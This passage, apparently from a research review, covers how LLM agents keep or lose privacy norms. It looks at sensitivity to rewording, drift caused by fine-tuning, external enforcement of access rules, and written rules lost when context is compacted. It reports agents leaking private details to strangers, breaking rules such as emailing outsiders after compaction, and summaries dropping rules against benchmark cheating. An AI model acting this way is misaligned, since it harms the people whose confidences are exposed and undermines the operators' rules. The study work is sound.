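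Newer models are probably less sensitive to rewording, though the direct evidence is weak. GPT-4o-mini varied least in *LLM-CI*, but the researchers gave it only three wordings. Yi and colleagues found that rewording still mattered with models from early 2025. More recent results come from subjects other than privacy. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models showed no reliable change across 262 reworded dilemmas about whether to protect a living being or an object first. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that rewording significantly changed models' preferences in 10% of comparisons, while changing the deployment setting did so in 37%. If the same pattern holds for privacy norms, moving an agent to a new job is a better reason to retest it than a change in wording.

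### Adapting to a norm or losing it

Those who favour learning can reply that people aren't perfectly consistent either. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which people shared more with a conversational agent that disclosed something about itself. Priyanshu and colleagues cite studies in which people disclose more when those around them do. But coworkers would still object if a human colleague revealed the surgery because everyone else was gossiping.

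Some changes in an agent's behavior are correct, because an agent that behaved identically in every setting would often be wrong. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticizes attempts to apply contextual integrity for tending to fix the norms in advance, although the theory is meant to follow norms as society changes. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters can't handle privacy because the same detail may be appropriate to share with a close friend but not with a manager.

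Nissenbaum's ethical assessment of new practices also offers a way to tell adaptation from erosion. As Shvartzshnaider and colleagues describe it, the assessment ends either in changing the norm to fit the new flow or in stopping the flow. The table applies this to an agent that begins mentioning the operation to the team:

| What happened beforehand | Has the norm changed? | What the agent has done |
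|---|---|---|
| The employee told the team and said she was happy to talk about it | Yes, she changed the terms | Adapted |
| Another agent posted a different colleague's diagnosis | No | Lost the norm |
| The company fine-tuned the model on customer support conversations | No | Lost the norm |
| The manager reworded a request for handover notes | No | Lost the norm |

The case is harder if every agent in the office begins posting the reasons for absences and nobody objects. The practice has changed, but the new one may still discourage employees from telling their managers why they are away. The team's silence also doesn't mean that the person who is ill has given permission, just as a user who doesn't correct an agent's guess hasn't given it permission to store that guess.

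An agent should also apply a learned norm only in the setting that justified it. Goel and colleagues' models learned a permission that was right for an office assistant, then disclosed private information to strangers. After each change to its agent, a company could check for this by testing the agent in unrelated settings as well as the intended one.

Such a test has to include changes that should alter the agent's behaviour. Otherwise an agent that never adapts would get a perfect score. *LLM-CI*'s questions are a useful starting point because they vary the terms of a flow as well as the wording. Llama-3.1-8B rated most flows from a fitness tracker "somewhat unacceptable". If the owner had consented, it rated most of them "somewhat acceptable", except when the recipient was a government intelligence agency. A model that keeps responding to consent but not to phrasing is following something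 like a norm, and it has lost that norm if fine-tuning makes it approve the flows without consent too.

### What happens to written rules

A rule that software enforces outside the model avoids much of this. *Privacy Conductor* tests such a rule for a fictional clinic, where a fixed program decides which of 24 people may receive each of 105 documents. The program never reads the wording of a request, so rephrasing can't change its decisions. With labels written by a person, it made all 2,520 decisions as the policy required.

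The program's decisions can still vary when a model writes the labels. Depending on the model, 9 to 64 of the 2,520 decisions gave someone a document that the policy withheld from them, and 26 to 100 refused someone a document that it allowed them. When each model labeled the same documents five times from identical instructions, 13 to 124 of the program's decisions changed. CIMemories found similar variation in what models disclose across repeated runs.

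Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4-nano changed the fewest decisions, while Opus 4.8 changed 115, though Anthropic's models ran at settings that allow more randomness. Taking a majority vote over the five attempts didn't reliably help either. With Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single attempt. Labelling each document only once would stop the variation but make that attempt's mistakes permanent.

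The models were much better at describing documents than at deciding who should see them. They matched the policy's sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but matched its list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. *Privacy Conductor* therefore recommends that a model draft the descriptions and an accountable person approve the access list, though the researchers haven't tested that arrangement. In the surgery example, a model could label the email as health information, and the manager could confirm who may read it.

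Software also enforces only what the rule specifies. Liu's audience rule would keep any mention of the operation out of the team's channel, even if other agents were posting freely. It wouldn't stop the manager and the agent from adding to the record, because both are allowed to see it. A deletion deadline would limit that.

Rules that exist only as text in the model's input are much more fragile. When an agent's input grows too long, its software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents on seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No agent broke a rule while the full text was in view, but after one compaction, agents broke rules in 30% of trials. On the five models where a judge checked whether the summaries kept the rules, agents broke 38% of the rules that had been lost and none of those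 that remained.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of loss on long programming tasks. Of three rules against cheating, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A privacy norm such as "keep the reason between us" is the kind of instruction these summaries tend to drop.

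Norms that a model learned in training can outlast written ones. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms that models often follow without being told. It never led an agent to disclose a customer's social security number. General training may therefore keep an agent protecting obvious secrets after the written rule is gone, but whether it honours the employee's request for confidentiality depends on the text of that request surviving.

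A simple remedy is to restore the rules after every compaction. When Chen had the software do this, violations returned to 0%, and the fix added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. A company could do the same with the terms in the employee's email. The agent would then still have "until she is back" in its context in April, but it would have to recognise from her messages that she had returned.
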